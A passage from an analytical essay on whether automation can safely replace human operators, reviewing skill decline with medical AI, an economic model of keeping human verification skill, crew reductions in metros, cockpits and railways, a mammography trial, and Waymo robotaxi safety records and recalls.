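So far, the colonoscopy studies do not support the fear that AI harms trainees' skills. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI and did no worse without it afterwards. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, though the study included only six doctors. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, still worry that trainees will learn to look for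 the AI's markers instead of the growths.

These results may not carry over to other kinds of automation. Software that marks a growth also shows the trainee what a growth looks like, and the trainee still handles the camera. An autopilot does the flying itself, so a new pilot gets no practice in it. We might expect the greatest loss of skill where the machine does the whole job, but researchers would need to follow newcomers for years to find out. None of the studies here did so.

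### A better tool can make skill a poor investment

A company can lose its human fallback even if nobody is careless and everyone understands the risk. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how this happens. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

In the model, an organisation has to catch a certain kind of error, such as a dangerous bug in its software. It has an automatic checker that sometimes breaks down, and staff who can look for errors themselves. Staff skill shrinks by 15% per period unless the organisation pays for training or has staff do some of the work by hand, which is slower than leaving it to the machine. The organisation picks the combination of training and manual work that minimises their cost plus the expected harm from missed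 errors.

People and machine both supply evidence about whether an error is present, and the model adds their contributions together. Let k be the skill that staff have acquired and c the checker's contribution. With a false alarm on 5% of sound work, the chance of detecting an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + k + c) − 1.645)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The 0.25 is what people can contribute without special training, and 1.645 is the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%.

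Suppose training would raise operator skill, k, from 1 to 2. With a weak checker (c = 2.25), detection would rise from 59% to 68%. With a strong one (c = 16), it would rise only from 99.4% to 99.6%. If the checker broke down, the same training would raise detection by 14 points, from 30% to 44%. But a working checker has only a 3% chance of being down in the next period, so the organisation gives this benefit little weight. It cuts practice, and skill shrinks until further cuts would lose more than they save.

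Gan and Gan solved the model for three checkers and simulated a breakdown after a long period without one.

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Detection while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

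These percentages come from a model whose inputs Gan and Gan chose for illustration, so they don't measure how far skill falls in practice. They show that a large drop is possible even when managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error.

While the checkers work, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 0.7% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 13.2%. Anybody comparing their records would think the strongest checker had made its organisation about nineteen times safer, and would not see that that organisation's staff could catch only about one error in five without the checker.

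Even so, the organisation with the strongest checker may have made the right choice. Averaged over good periods and breakdowns, it misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weakest checker, although during breakdowns it misses 41.3% against 23.0%. Letting skill decline is therefore reasonable if errors are equally common at all times, but not if a single event can both disable the checker and introduce errors, a common-cause failure of the kind that concerns chemical engineers. An organisation would keep too little skill if it ignored that possibility or bore only part of the harm. With the middle checker, detection at the start of a breakdown falls from 50% to 23% if the organisation bears 30% of the harm.

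Gan and Gan calculate that an organisation planning to retrain staff only when a problem arises must start with more skill than it needs. If staff lose 10% of their skill per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the required level. Accepting more false alarms is a quicker remedy. If staff flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the strongest checker detects 50.6% of errors at the start of the breakdown instead of 21.5%.

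The result depends on human and machine evidence being interchangeable. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, and cheap training could replace the lost practice. The model also covers only breakdowns that people know about. Staff can't increase their own checking if nobody realises that the tool is approving bad work. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation does not isolate the mechanism they describe.

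### Rules that require practice

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan summarise the US rules for reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. All licence holders take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

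These rules keep people doing the job, but not always its hardest parts. A quiet shift at a reactor counts towards the requirement as much as an eventful one. A pilot can satisfy the 90-day rule and leave the rest of each flight to the autopilot, so the rule does little to maintain the skills that the pilots Casner studied lacked, such as navigating without a map display. The annual emergency drills for reactor operators are closer to the practice people need to take over when automation fails.

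In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration cited an increase in handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the agency had no procedure for ensuring that pilots who had learned to use and monitor automation could still fly well by hand, and that it was not well placed to determine how often they flew manually.

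According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the software that airlines use to review flight data. Most respondents thought that simulator training alone was not enough. Pilots who answer a survey on manual flying may care about it more than most, but their complaint is plausible because such software would flag clumsy practice. Some operators choose manual control without encouragement. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual.

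She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or train on simulators if that was impossible. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn quick and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses.

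Doctors have proposed something similar to Bainbridge's hands-on period. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled work with AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that doctors can sensibly shift their attention to other tasks, as long as the institution preserves the abilities it would need if the software failed. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, so if the software caused their decline, that much unaided practice did not prevent it.

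Nobody has shown that any of these measures keeps operators able to contain a failure, though there is indirect support for them. Pilots with more recent practice tend to fly better by hand, and Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. To test the effect directly, they propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and then measuring how well each team does without it. Also assigning extra training at random would show whether training prevents the decline.

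An employer could start with a simpler test by planting known errors in sound work and counting how many its staff catch unaided. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound examples would be enough to distinguish staff who catch half the errors from staff who catch 90%, but not to detect the skill lost in a single period without practice.

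## What happened when trains, cockpits and clinics cut operators

An employer could plant errors to learn what its operators can catch. Removing operators is a cruder test, and railways, airlines and hospitals have all tried it. Most removed one person from a team, but some metros removed all staff from their trains.

### Metros without drivers

Kobe, Japan, opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille, France, opened a driverless metro in 1983. By 2018 the world had more than 1,000 km of such lines. Computers set each train's speed, stop it at the platform and work the doors. Staff in a control room can halt trains and speak to passengers, and others go out to trains that break down. Each of these operators looks after many trains and is usually too far away to contain a failure that develops in seconds.

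In October 1993, a train on a driverless line in Osaka ran past its stopping point at the terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. Investigators suspected that a relay had failed to pass on the command to brake. In June 2019, a train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off from its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers about 25 metres behind it, injuring more than a dozen people. A wire that carried the direction signal to the motors had broken, and the motors kept their previous setting. The company put drivers back on its trains for about three months.

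A driver might well have caught both failures. A train accelerating at one metre per second squared takes about seven seconds to cover 25 metres, and a driver in the cab at Yokohama would have felt the train moving backwards. Nobody was aboard to pull the emergency brake, so m was 1.

But trains with human drivers have had deadlier crashes in similar places. In 1975 a London Underground driver ran a train into the end wall of a dead-end tunnel at Moorgate, and in 2006 a metro train in Valencia took a bend at about twice the speed limit and derailed. Each crash killed 43 people. The collisions in Osaka and Yokohama killed nobody. A third collision, on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, also killed nobody but injured more than 200 people. An employee was driving one of the two trains by hand after a fault and had taken it the wrong way.

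Equipment that automatically brakes a speeding train could probably have prevented the Moorgate and Valencia crashes without removing the driver, so some of the advantage of driverless lines comes from protection that staffed lines could also have. Still, after four decades there is no sign that driverless metros are more dangerous than staffed ones. The objection's fourth premise, that nothing replaces operators equally well, therefore looks false for metros.

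Engineers designed most of these lines to run without drivers. Trains have the track to themselves, usually in tunnels or on viaducts, and at many stations doors along the platform edge keep people off it. Most lines opened without drivers, so they have no earlier record with drivers for comparison. Line 1 in Paris, which opened in 1900, is an exception. The operating company fitted platform doors at every station, then ran driverless trains among staffed ones for about a year before withdrawing the last drivers in 2012. The doors can also trap people. In January 2022, a passenger on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 died after a platform door trapped her, although an employee tried to free her.

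### From three people in the cockpit to two

Airlines cut cockpit crews from five people to two over several decades, removing one job at a time (Asokan, 2016, *System architecture for single-pilot aircraft in commercial air transport operations*). Radio operators and navigators went first, as better equipment took over their work. The flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and pressure systems from a panel of gauges, went last.

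In the new jets of the early 1980s, computers ran many of these systems automatically and showed the pilots a message when something went wrong. The pilots' union ALPA wanted to keep a third crew member. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force under John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration, to settle the dispute. The task force compared jets flown by two people with jets flown by three and found no safety advantage for the larger crew. It concluded two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80, which was already in service, and the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310. Boeing had built the first 767s with a station for an engineer and had to convert them.

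Since then, fatal accidents per flight have fallen several-fold. This is the strongest evidence that removing an operator can be safe, because the change eventually covered nearly every large airliner in the world and critics had predicted harm. But over the same decades, cockpits also gained better warnings of high ground and other aircraft, engines became more reliable, and airlines began training crews to work as a team. These improvements would have hidden a 10% rise in the accident rate caused by removing the engineer, so the record shows only that any harm was small compared with the gains.

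An extra person could also be distracted with the rest of the crew. In December 1972, all three crew members of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were dealing with a burnt-out landing-gear light, and none of them noticed in time that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude. The aircraft flew into the Everglades, and 101 people died. A third person does seem to have helped on some flights, such as Lion Air 043 with its off-duty pilot, but these are so rare that they barely affect the accident rate.

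The change also left two pilots, who still cross-checked each other and dealt with malfunctions. The evidence therefore concerns smaller crews, and we cannot assume it applies to an empty cockpit or even one with a single pilot.

### Simulated failures with one pilot missing

NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration tested 36 airline pilots, in 18 two-person crews, in a Boeing 737-800 simulator to find out what the second pilot contributes. The crews flew from Denver towards Albuquerque while the experimenters made equipment fail. In some runs, both pilots worked throughout. In others, the captain began the run resting, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and returned two minutes after the failure or the first officer's call. In the rest, one pilot flew alone. The cockpit was a standard 737's, with nothing added to compensate for the missing pilot.

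In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe a leak that emptied one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems and could disconnect the autopilot. Six crews faced the leak in each crewing arrangement. Crews of two started the correct checklist in just under a minute on average. The smaller crews took about three times as long, though for those with a resting captain the two-minute delay explains most of the difference. Once they had found the checklist, the smaller crews did not take significantly longer to complete it.

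Two of the six solo pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One slowed for a holding pattern with the automation in the wrong mode, and the aircraft dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other spent almost ten minutes on checklists while the aircraft lost 12,000 feet with nobody actively flying it, though it stayed on a path controllers had already approved. In another run, a returning captain started partway down the checklist because the first officer had not said where to begin, and the crew never switched off the hydraulic pumps, one of which could have burned out or caught fire. All 18 aircraft landed safely.

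In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report a harder test in which crews lost both main electrical generators. This left them with no autopilot, flight instruments on one side only, and battery power guaranteed for about 30 minutes. Crews of every size struggled. None managed the cabin pressure properly, and nearly all landed about 20 knots too fast.

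The worst landings came from the smaller crews. One solo pilot never extended the flaps and touched down at 200 knots instead of about 140, above the tyres' design speed. A crew whose captain had been resting hit the runway harder than the aircraft's design limit. Both aircraft ran off the side of the runway before the pilots steered them back. Two other solo pilots abandoned their first approach, one of them because the aircraft was so far off course that the instrument was at the end of its scale.

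The experiment included four more failures. Etherington, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, examine one in which the crew could no longer trust the airspeed readings. Werfelman (2018), in *Cutting Back?*, summarises the researchers' results for all six. Crews of two used checklists more accurately and kept closer to the intended path. Solo pilots had significantly more work and dropped some tasks, and they made more errors than crews with a resting pilot. The researchers counted every run as ending in a safe landing, although two aircraft left the runway.

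The pilots rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing broke. Pilots have jobs to protect, so these ratings are weaker evidence than the delays and lost altitude. The safe landings are also weak evidence of low crash risk, because each of the two failures described in detail had only six solo runs. If a solo pilot had a one-in-ten chance of crashing after a particular failure, all six runs would still end without a crash 53% of the time.

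The experiment shows fairly clearly that a second pilot speeds up the response to a failure and catches mistakes, at least in a cockpit built for two. It cannot show how a single pilot would do in a cockpit designed for one, where a new system might find the checklist and monitor the altitude.

### One pilot awake in cruise

Aircraft makers and airlines have looked at a smaller step called extended minimum crew operations. Airlines now carry three or four pilots on long flights so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. Under the proposal, one of two pilots would fly alone in cruise while the other rested, and both would work during takeoff and landing. NASA tested much the same arrangement in its runs with a resting captain.

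The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, of the single-pilot concept. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) covers the simulator experiments, which included both normal flights and failures. In its final report in June 2025, the study team concluded that a level of safety equal to that of a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated" (quoted in African Pilot, *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*).

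AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the unresolved risks of flying with one pilot were that the pilot might become incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and that nobody would be there to cross-check. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA will reconsider only after a "smart cockpit" has been developed and tested. It would have to monitor the pilot's health and workload, watch for security threats and act as a backup on its own.

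AFM's headline goes further than the study, because failing to show that two arrangements are equally safe is different from showing that one is worse. AINonline's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) describes the result as a need for more research and new technology. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the agency had already moved its target date for a decision from 2027 to 2030 in January 2025. On that schedule, the proposal is still at the research stage in 2026. Harris's *Single-pilot airline operations* gives the international minimum for large passenger aircraft as two pilots.

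EASA left the burden of proof with those who wanted to remove a pilot. It did not accept decades of safe cruising with two pilots at the controls as evidence that one would be enough.

### One radiologist in place of two

The best experiment on removing operators is a Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI, because it assigned patients at random. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to that arrangement or to one in which AI software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the examinations and two read those with the highest scores, so a radiologist still looked at every examination.

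AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% in the AI group. They found 338 cancers in that group and 262 in the other, an increase of 29%, without raising more false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not show how many the readers missed, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 and 93 women.

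ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The numbers are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. The researchers had set out to show that reading with AI was not appreciably worse than using two radiologists, and the trial does support that.

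If interval cancers count as misses, two radiologists missed 93 of the 355 cancers found at or after screening (26%), and the AI with its smaller team missed 82 of 420 (20%). These rates are approximate because some interval cancers had not started to grow at the time of the scan, and the software may find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

Few other cases here allow a comparison like this. A woman whose cancer is missed usually comes back to a doctor, so the researchers could count the misses in both groups. But the trial tested radiologists while the software was working, so it could not show how well they would read scans without it after years of use, the question the colonoscopy studies raise.

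### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

Montreal, Maine & Atlantic, a small freight railway, cut its crews with less care, and by 2012 it was running some trains through Quebec with only one person aboard. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes and took a taxi to a hotel. The lead locomotive was smoking, and it later caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine, as the railway's instructions required, which stopped the supply of air to the brakes. A little after midnight the train rolled about seven miles downhill, reached 65 mph and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic. The fires and explosions killed 47 people.

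The Transportation Safety Board of Canada said it could not conclude whether having a one-person crew contributed to the accident. Its *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* lists 18 causes and contributing factors, and crew size is not among them.

The board looked first at the hand brakes. The engineer had set seven and the company's rule required nine, but tests showed that even nine would not have held the train once the air brakes had leaked off. One person could have set enough in a reasonable time. But the engineer had tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so he could not tell from the test that the hand brakes were too weak. The board thought he would probably not have realised he needed more even with a colleague there.

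A second crew member could have made more difference in dealing with the smoke. The engineer discussed it by radio with a controller in Maine, and they agreed to leave the locomotive running until morning, although a company procedure required crews to shut down an engine with abnormal smoke. The only person who questioned the decision was the taxi driver, who had noticed oil landing on the windshield. A conductor might also have objected, and with more authority, but the board declined to speculate about whether one would have.

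Some of the board's evidence counts against one-person crews. In a survey of the railway's trains, two-person crews set the minimum number of hand brakes more consistently than lone operators. The board also cited a 1996 accident on another Quebec railway in which investigators had found one-person operation to be a factor. It identified a risk that a railway might cut crews without working out what could go wrong, but did not list this among the causes of the accident it was investigating.

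Montreal, Maine & Atlantic had done this. Its risk assessment covered mainly moving trains and left out how one person would secure a parked one. The company planned about four hours of training for solo work but often gave much less, in the hour before an engineer's first trip alone. Canada's transport department did not check that the railway had taken the precautions it promised. Since a rule change in 2008, railways had not needed the department's approval to run trains with one person.

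Nobody was aboard when the train began to move, and a second crew member would presumably have been at the hotel too, so stopping it depended on the equipment. The parked train looked safe, but it stayed put only while an engine ran. When the engine stopped, air leaked from the brake system too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes. The railway had also left the train on the main track, although the siding beside it had a device that would have derailed a runaway before it left Nantes.

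Afterwards the company stopped using one-person crews, and within three weeks the Canadian government required at least two people on trains carrying tank cars of dangerous goods. The board did not call for an end to one-person trains. It said experience in other countries showed they could be safe if railways identified the risks and managed them with technology and procedures.

### Whether the easy cases went first

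The successful reductions have several things in common. A metro train can stop, and its track is closed to everyone else. Airliners kept two pilots, and breast screening kept at least one radiologist, with another scan due within about two years. The changes were also gradual, and somebody examined whether they were safe. Montreal, Maine & Atlantic examined the safety of its own reduction only superficially.

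These successes may not be a good guide to future removals, because designers naturally automate the easiest work first. Flight engineers mostly watched gauges and turned switches by rule, so software could take over their job. The two remaining pilots kept the tasks that were harder to write down, so the flight engineer's removal is weak evidence about what would happen if one of them were removed.

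The list of successful removals therefore has a bias much like the one in the accident record. When a regulator rejects a dangerous proposal, no accident follows, so nobody can count the proposal as a failure. If single-pilot cruise would have caused crashes, EASA's caution keeps those crashes out of the record. People who look only at the removals that went ahead will find them safer than the average proposal.

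Choosing which operators to remove is part of how these industries stay safe, and if regulators keep choosing well, the next removals could be as safe as the last. Some people also doubted beforehand that the past removals would be safe. The Air Line Pilots Association thought the third crew member was needed for safety, but decades of two-pilot flying have given little support to that view, so even people who do the job can be wrong when they warn that an operator is indispensable.

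But the reply holds only where somebody does the selecting. The American task force examined accident records before two-pilot crews became standard, and EASA asked for evidence of equal safety before it would let one pilot fly alone. In Quebec, the rules let the railway decide for itself. These cases also give little guidance on machines that move among the public in the open, because none of them involved removing the last person from one.

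## Robotaxis without drivers

Robotaxis, which drive among the public, are the largest current test of a narrow system without an operator aboard. Alphabet's self-driving company, Waymo, runs the biggest American service, with cars in 15 US cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that they provide more than half a million rides a week.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

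By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes their crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. The rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
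| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo's researchers used police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas where its cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. People crash more often in dense districts, so the researchers gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo has to report even minor contacts, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so the researchers also raised the human injury rate.

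The last adjustment is easy to dispute because it is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The reduction varies more by city, from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Waymo employees helped write that study, so it is only partly independent. Other researchers can repeat the crash comparison, because Waymo bases it on public reports and releases its data. Outside analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

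The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody has the mileage data to calculate separate crash rates for sober, attentive drivers or for professional taxi drivers. A careful taxi driver probably crashes less often than the benchmark rate, so the 82% probably overstates what a passenger gains by switching from such a driver to a robotaxi.

An ordinary car has little automation to fail, so almost every crash its driver causes belongs to h, the accidents that operators cause. Removing the driver eliminates those crashes. Nobody was at the wheel during these 271.3 million miles, so no driver was masking the software's failures. The objection's fourth premise, that nothing replaces the operator equally well, looks false for injury crashes on city streets.

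Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. Average drivers might be expected to have about three deaths over this distance, based on the US rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's researchers instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

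### How remote staff help a car

A robotaxi without a driver can still get help from a person. For example, when Waymo's software cannot determine whether a row of cones closes a lane, it can send a request to a remote assistance centre.

1. The car sends its question and keeps working on the problem, slowing or stopping if it has to.
2. An agent looks at live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected.
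3. The agent answers the question, marks a lane as closed or proposes a path.
4. The software weighs the answer against what its sensors detect. It can reject the suggestion, and it does all the steering and braking.

Waymo cites an outside audit that found its cars autonomous by industry standards. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that "it is not autonomous driving", because so many people work behind the scenes. Both are describing the same arrangement, in which nobody approves each action but the agents can influence what a car does while it is driving. That influence makes the agents operators.

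Remote agents are a limited safeguard. An agent mostly sees a problem only after the software flags its own uncertainty. If the software confidently misreads a scene, it sends no request, and the agent will almost certainly miss the error. Agents also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin sent an agent a query about whether a school bus ahead had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered no and the car drove past the bus, according to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board.

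In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since closed, said in 2023 that it had one agent for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. If each of Waymo's 70 agents deals with one car at a time, they can help at most 2.3% of the fleet at once. This works as long as cars seldom need help and don't all need it at once.

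### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights across much of the city went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked a human agent for confirmation before crossing. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waiting cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and some blocked traffic that was already slow.

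Waymo suspended the service that evening, instructed its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Rides resumed the next day. Stopping to request human guidance is a sensible fallback for one car at one broken signal, but it worked badly when a single event led many cars to make the same request. Records from ordinary days would not have shown this problem.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its service was small. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would ask for confirmation less often. This leaves fewer cars waiting, but people also check fewer of the cars' decisions.

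### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Its crash comparison covers only surface streets, so the good record described above provides little evidence about driving at freeway speed.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A Waymo committee restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents, and the company recalled 3,871 vehicles through a software update. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction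 zone, so the remedy relied partly on people. Cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June.

The recall report gives a cause for the 13 incidents but does not include how any of them ended. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to an interview with a couple who said their robotaxi had sped through a construction zone with police following.

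The problem continued with the new software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Separately, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to overtake California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, holding back the vehicles behind them. It moved onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

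On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. It still tests on freeways, but for now with a specialist behind the wheel.

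On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until it has a software fix. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

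| Failure in 2026 | How it ended | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 entries into freeway construction zones, April and May | Not given in the recall report | Waymo staff restricted freeway driving |
| 11 closed-lane incidents, October and November | No collisions or injuries | The state barred the cars from freeways, then Waymo stopped freeway rides elsewhere |
| Attempt to pass a police traffic break, November | Police blocked the car | Police contained it on the spot |
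| Officer directing traffic hidden from the car | Collision | Nobody stopped the car in time |

A driver would have had a good chance of preventing most of these incidents, since cones and closure signs are meant for drivers to see. With no driver, other people contained the failures. Police on Interstate 280 stopped a car while it was doing the wrong thing. Waymo's committee and the state regulator kept more cars from entering closed lanes, but did nothing for a car already in one. The committee acted within a day in May, but in the autumn the incidents went on for more than five weeks before the state stepped in.

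None of the 11 autumn incidents led to a collision, but that is only weak reassurance. If one in ten such incidents led to a collision, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing none in 11. Road workers may also have prevented collisions by moving out of the way, and no company or agency counts such cases.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall's software update had failed, and Claims Journal reported that most of the violations came after the update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, in May 2026, because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

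In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal investigators are still looking into the crash. If Waymo's account is right, the software handled the emergency better than a person would have, and it happened far too quickly for remote staff to help.

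### Counting the times a test driver took over

Robotaxi testing has produced a count of human interventions, which the accident record lacks and few industries publish. Starting with the 2015 reports, California made companies that test with a person at the wheel report each time the driver took over because the technology had failed or because safe driving required it.

Comparisons between companies are unreliable, partly because each company decides which takeovers count. Apple, which changed its threshold partway through 2018, reported one takeover for every 1.1 miles that year, but one for roughly every 2,000 miles when it counted only those it considered important. In the 2019 reports, the Chinese company Baidu averaged 18,050 miles per takeover, against about 13,200 for Waymo. But Baidu had only six takeovers in about 108,000 miles, so a few more would have changed the order. A company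 can also improve its figure by testing on easy roads, and trying new software in difficult traffic makes the figure worse. The figures exclude driverless trips and requests to remote staff.

Most takeovers do not prevent a crash, so the raw count overstates f, the rate of dangerous failures. In its first report, Google, whose project later became Waymo, corrected for this by replaying in a simulator the 69 times a driver had taken over for safety. In the simulations, the car hit something 13 times, including two traffic cones. The takeovers occurred over about 424,000 miles, so drivers averted roughly 31 contacts per million miles.

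In 2020, Waymo ran similar simulations for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. A trained operator was at the wheel for nearly all of them. The cars were in 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added 29 that would have happened if the operators had not taken over, or about 5 per million miles. Part of the improvement since Google's report may be because Phoenix's suburbs are easy to drive in.

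These are unusually direct measurements of masked failures. Counting only the 18 actual contacts would have made the software look 2.6 times safer than it was without its operators (47 ÷ 18). The operators missed at most 38% of the contacts, and probably a smaller share of those they could have prevented, because a driver can do little about being hit from behind at a red light. Both estimates depend on Waymo's simulations, which rest on assumptions about how other people on the road would have reacted. Most of the contacts were minor, so the 2.6 ratio may not hold for serious crashes.

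Waymo published these figures in October 2020, the month it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. Before relying on cars without operators, it had estimated the problems its operators caught.

### Tesla's safety monitors

When Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat to watch the car and stop it if necessary. In January 2026, the company began giving some rides without these monitors. It has not published how often the monitors intervened. California requires companies to report when a human takes over from a self-driving test car, but Tesla has reported no autonomous test miles there for years. Its ride service in that state began with human drivers using driver-assistance software, which the reports do not cover.

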